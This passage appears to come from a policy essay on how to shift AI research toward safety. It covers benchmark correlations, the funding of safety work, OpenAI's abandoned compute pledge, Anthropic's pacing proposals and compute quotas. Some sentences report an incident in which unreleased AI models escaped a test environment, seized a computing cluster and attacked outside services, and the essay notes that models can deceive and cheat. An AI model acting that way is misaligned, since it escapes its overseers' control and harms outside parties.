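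A meaningless test would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A high correlation could mean that capabilities research makes models safer, but it could also arise because both benchmarks test the same skill or because richer companies do more of both kinds of research. We therefore can't convert these percentages into δ, the spillover constant in the formulas for directed technical change.

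The results also come from an earlier generation of models. The most capable model in a sample of the scores was Mixtral 8x22B, which answered questions but rarely acted on its own. Newer systems work as agents, and more capable agents can fail in ways that a conversation test would not detect. Greater capability made a failure more dangerous in July 2026, when several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

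### One kind of research or two?

The high correlations weaken the idea that safety and capabilities are two separate sectors competing for researchers. If a larger model automatically scores better on a safety benchmark, and customers pay for the larger model, the market already rewards that part of safety. A subsidy based on benchmark scores would pay developers for capabilities research they would have done anyway.

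The two-sector model is more useful for the variation that capability does not explain. Differences in capability explain about 62 percent of the variation in the models' ranks on MT-Bench and about 39 percent on Chatbot Arena. The rest includes measurement error and may also include real differences in how carefully developers trained their models. A government could reward developers whose models are safer than others of the same capability. This would be closer to the definition of safety research used here, although developers might still train their models to do well on the chosen tests.

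Capabilities research also supplies better tools for safety research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The experiment covered one problem with a measurable result, so it does not show that AI can do safety research in general.

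The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's main scenario, assumes that safety research using 25 percent of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent used for capabilities research. Gan assumes the same ratio of one fifth. A ratio of one half would make a subsidy for safety much less effective at changing the direction of research.

### Who pays for safety

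In theory, customers who bear the cost of AI accidents will pay more for a safer model. The observed evidence is mostly indirect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

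If Amodei is right, visible safety practices help a company hire, which increases the private share of safety. But this is one executive's account of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Recruits are also more likely to reward a well-known policy than slow research that may never lead to a policy.

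Donors pay for some of the best-known outside testing of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies give it free access to their models. Some of them might be willing to pay for the testing, but because METR refuses payment, its growth depends on donations instead of sales.

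A larger market for outside testing may now develop. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent audits of their safety controls. Each company's own teams make sure the controls work, the auditors assess them, and a board committee oversees the results. The accord creates demand for inspection, but Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety research.

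Insurers could charge less for safer AI, but some would rather not cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. An exclusion gives the customer a reason to be careful, but it leaves no insurance price to reward a developer for lowering the risk.

Governments could also buy more safety work themselves. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates AI models, have a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day and a half.

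Some evidence suggests that government purchases can steer AI companies. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). A company that wins a contract with a police agency often gains access to the agency's surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. Beraja and colleagues compared companies before and after they won such contracts, and separated contracts that came with a lot of video from those with little. Companies with access to more video later developed considerably more commercial software.

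The government thus influenced what companies made for other customers, as a temporary tilt toward safety would need to do. But the effect came from data the companies could reuse, not only from the money. A contract for AI safety might work similarly if it gave developers something of lasting value, such as detailed records of AI failures. The study also shows that public buying can advance whatever the government wants, including surveillance.

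### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, and it created a team called Superalignment to do the work. In May 2024 both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

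OpenAI still has several safety teams, including ones for alignment, interpretability and robustness, but Arb Research finds no named successor to Superalignment among them. Jan Leike, one of Superalignment's two leaders, moved to Anthropic, so some of the team's expertise survived outside OpenAI. Expertise also survived elsewhere after several of the historical programmes ended early.

The pledge would have become less important even if OpenAI had kept it, because it was based on the company's compute in July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of the original amount is only 1.25 percent of its compute after four years. If it doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the share falls to less than 0.1 percent. Promising a constant share avoids this problem but costs far more as the company grows.

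The episode provides little evidence about whether a temporary shift toward safety would last, because the shift never fully happened. It does show how weak a voluntary promise can be when outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI did not publish how much compute the team received, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only from people who knew about it.

### A company tries to slow itself down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues instead that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He does not want to stop training, and he expects progress to remain fast. One reason he gives for slowing down is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Another is the attack on Hugging Face, since he fears that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

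Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the failures that matter now. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them for alignment. On this view, the value of a temporary shift toward safety research depends on when it happens, because safety research becomes more productive as models improve.

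His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the registration statement it filed in October suggested that it would go no further alone. Mowshowitz also found that the company's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, the process Amodei wants to slow.

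In November Anthropic went somewhat further by delaying the first stage of training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait may lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

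A two-week wait would slow progress by much less than the recent acceleration has sped it up. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company finished a new frontier model every three months and stopped all research for 14 days each time, progress would still be about 1.7 times as fast as a year earlier. In practice, researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the slowdown will be smaller.

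Outsiders can only partly check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions, but readers have to trust their judgment.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a dangerous race, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. A leader that sets the rules can choose ones that protect its position. The objection applies less to Amodei's proposals for legislation than to Anthropic's voluntary measures. In the November essay, Amodei asks for legal requirements on risk assessment, testing and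 outside evaluators, along with limits on speed. Mowshowitz supports several of these ideas but doubts that the safety practices Anthropic encourages others to copy are close to sufficient.

### Minimum shares of compute

Some proposals would set a minimum share of resources for safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in the journal Science for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring companies to use at least, for example, 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research.

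| Case | Safety's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in one week of July 2026 | 6% | Research compute |
| OpenAI's pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| AI Futures Project, initial minimum | 5% | All compute |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 25% | All compute |
| Bengio and colleagues | One third | Research budgets, including ethical use |

These shares can't be compared directly. Under the AI Futures Project's full proposal, safety would receive 25 of the 30 percentage points of compute not used to serve customers, or about 83 percent. That is more than twice the share that Bengio and colleagues want and about 14 times Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic would also have to give customers at least two and a half times their recent share of its compute. Since it has had more demand than it could serve, it could probably sell much of this compute, though perhaps at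 lower prices.

The AI Futures Project admits that fixed shares have a serious drawback. Most of the delay they create comes while AI is still relatively weak, but a slowdown would be most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with alignment. In Gan's simulations, early cuts to capabilities research work better, because an early delay gives safety researchers more time before every later level of capability. But Gan's main example assumes that AI does not make safety research more productive. If it does, a later slowdown could be more valuable.

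The group also suggests a rule that companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, which is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. The rule would matter mainly when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind a new one, whereas it is nearly as good when progress is slow. Inspectors would have to recognise when a company is using AI for research, but they would not have to decide whether the research concerns safety.

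### Can companies relabel their research?

The usual objection to a safety quota is that a company can meet it by calling other work safety research. The AI Futures Project takes this objection seriously, because most research probably contributes to both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far more about its work than a regulator does. The high correlations in *Safetywashing* strengthen the objection. A company could train a model to satisfy users better, call the work alignment and point to an improved benchmark score.

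Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the damage from relabelling. Suppose a new rule makes the lab in Gan's scenario raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, and the lab takes the extra compute from customers. If all of it goes to real safety research, safety knowledge grows about 62 percent faster. If half goes to relabelled capabilities research, safety knowledge still grows about 37 percent faster, but capabilities also advance about 10 percent faster than before the rule. Safety researchers then have less time at each level of capability, and the rule could do more harm than good if most of the work is mislabelled.

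The AI Futures Project's main answer is to require companies to publish the code and results of all research that counts toward the compute quota, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for relabelled capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Inspectors would mainly need to check that the company had published the results.

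This could make the safety research less useful. Researchers often need to test a company's newest models and production code, which the company will not want to reveal. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and let researchers ask outside auditors for more exceptions. It would start with a minimum of 5 percent, which is low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the minimum only if the research proved useful. Alternatively, auditors could keep the work private and estimate how much the company would gain from using it in its own models.

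The minimum share for customers provides further protection. With 70 percent of compute reserved for customers, a company that relabelled its entire safety quota would still have only 30 percent for capabilities research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's starting case. Inspectors can also tell serving customers from training models more easily than safety research from capabilities research. But a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data.

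None of these measures ensures that the research is good. A company could run thousands of nearly identical safety tests, publish them all and meet the quota honestly. Regulators could discourage this by counting only work that outside researchers judge useful, but they would then need the expert judgment that a simple quota was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Moving resources only when danger appears

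IFP proposes that the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only after a company crossed a threshold would the government encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as safety research, protecting society against AI-related harm, or widening the use of existing AI.

A conditional rule does little harm if the danger never appears, and people who disagree about the future of AI might still agree on a threshold. IFP also wants policies that do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. However, a company free to choose among the alternatives would probably shift its compute to paying customers before safety research, which mainly benefits outsiders. The rule would then slow capabilities research but do little to increase safety research unless the government also funded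 it.

The thresholds would also need reliable measurements, and recent measurements of the speed of AI progress conflict. Anthropic's own tests showed its capabilities improving faster than before, and METR later found a similar acceleration inside the company. But Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, according to IFP. The groups measure different models and tasks, so all of them may be right. A government that set a threshold for acceleration would have to choose one of these measures in advance, and that choice could determine whether the rule ever took effect.
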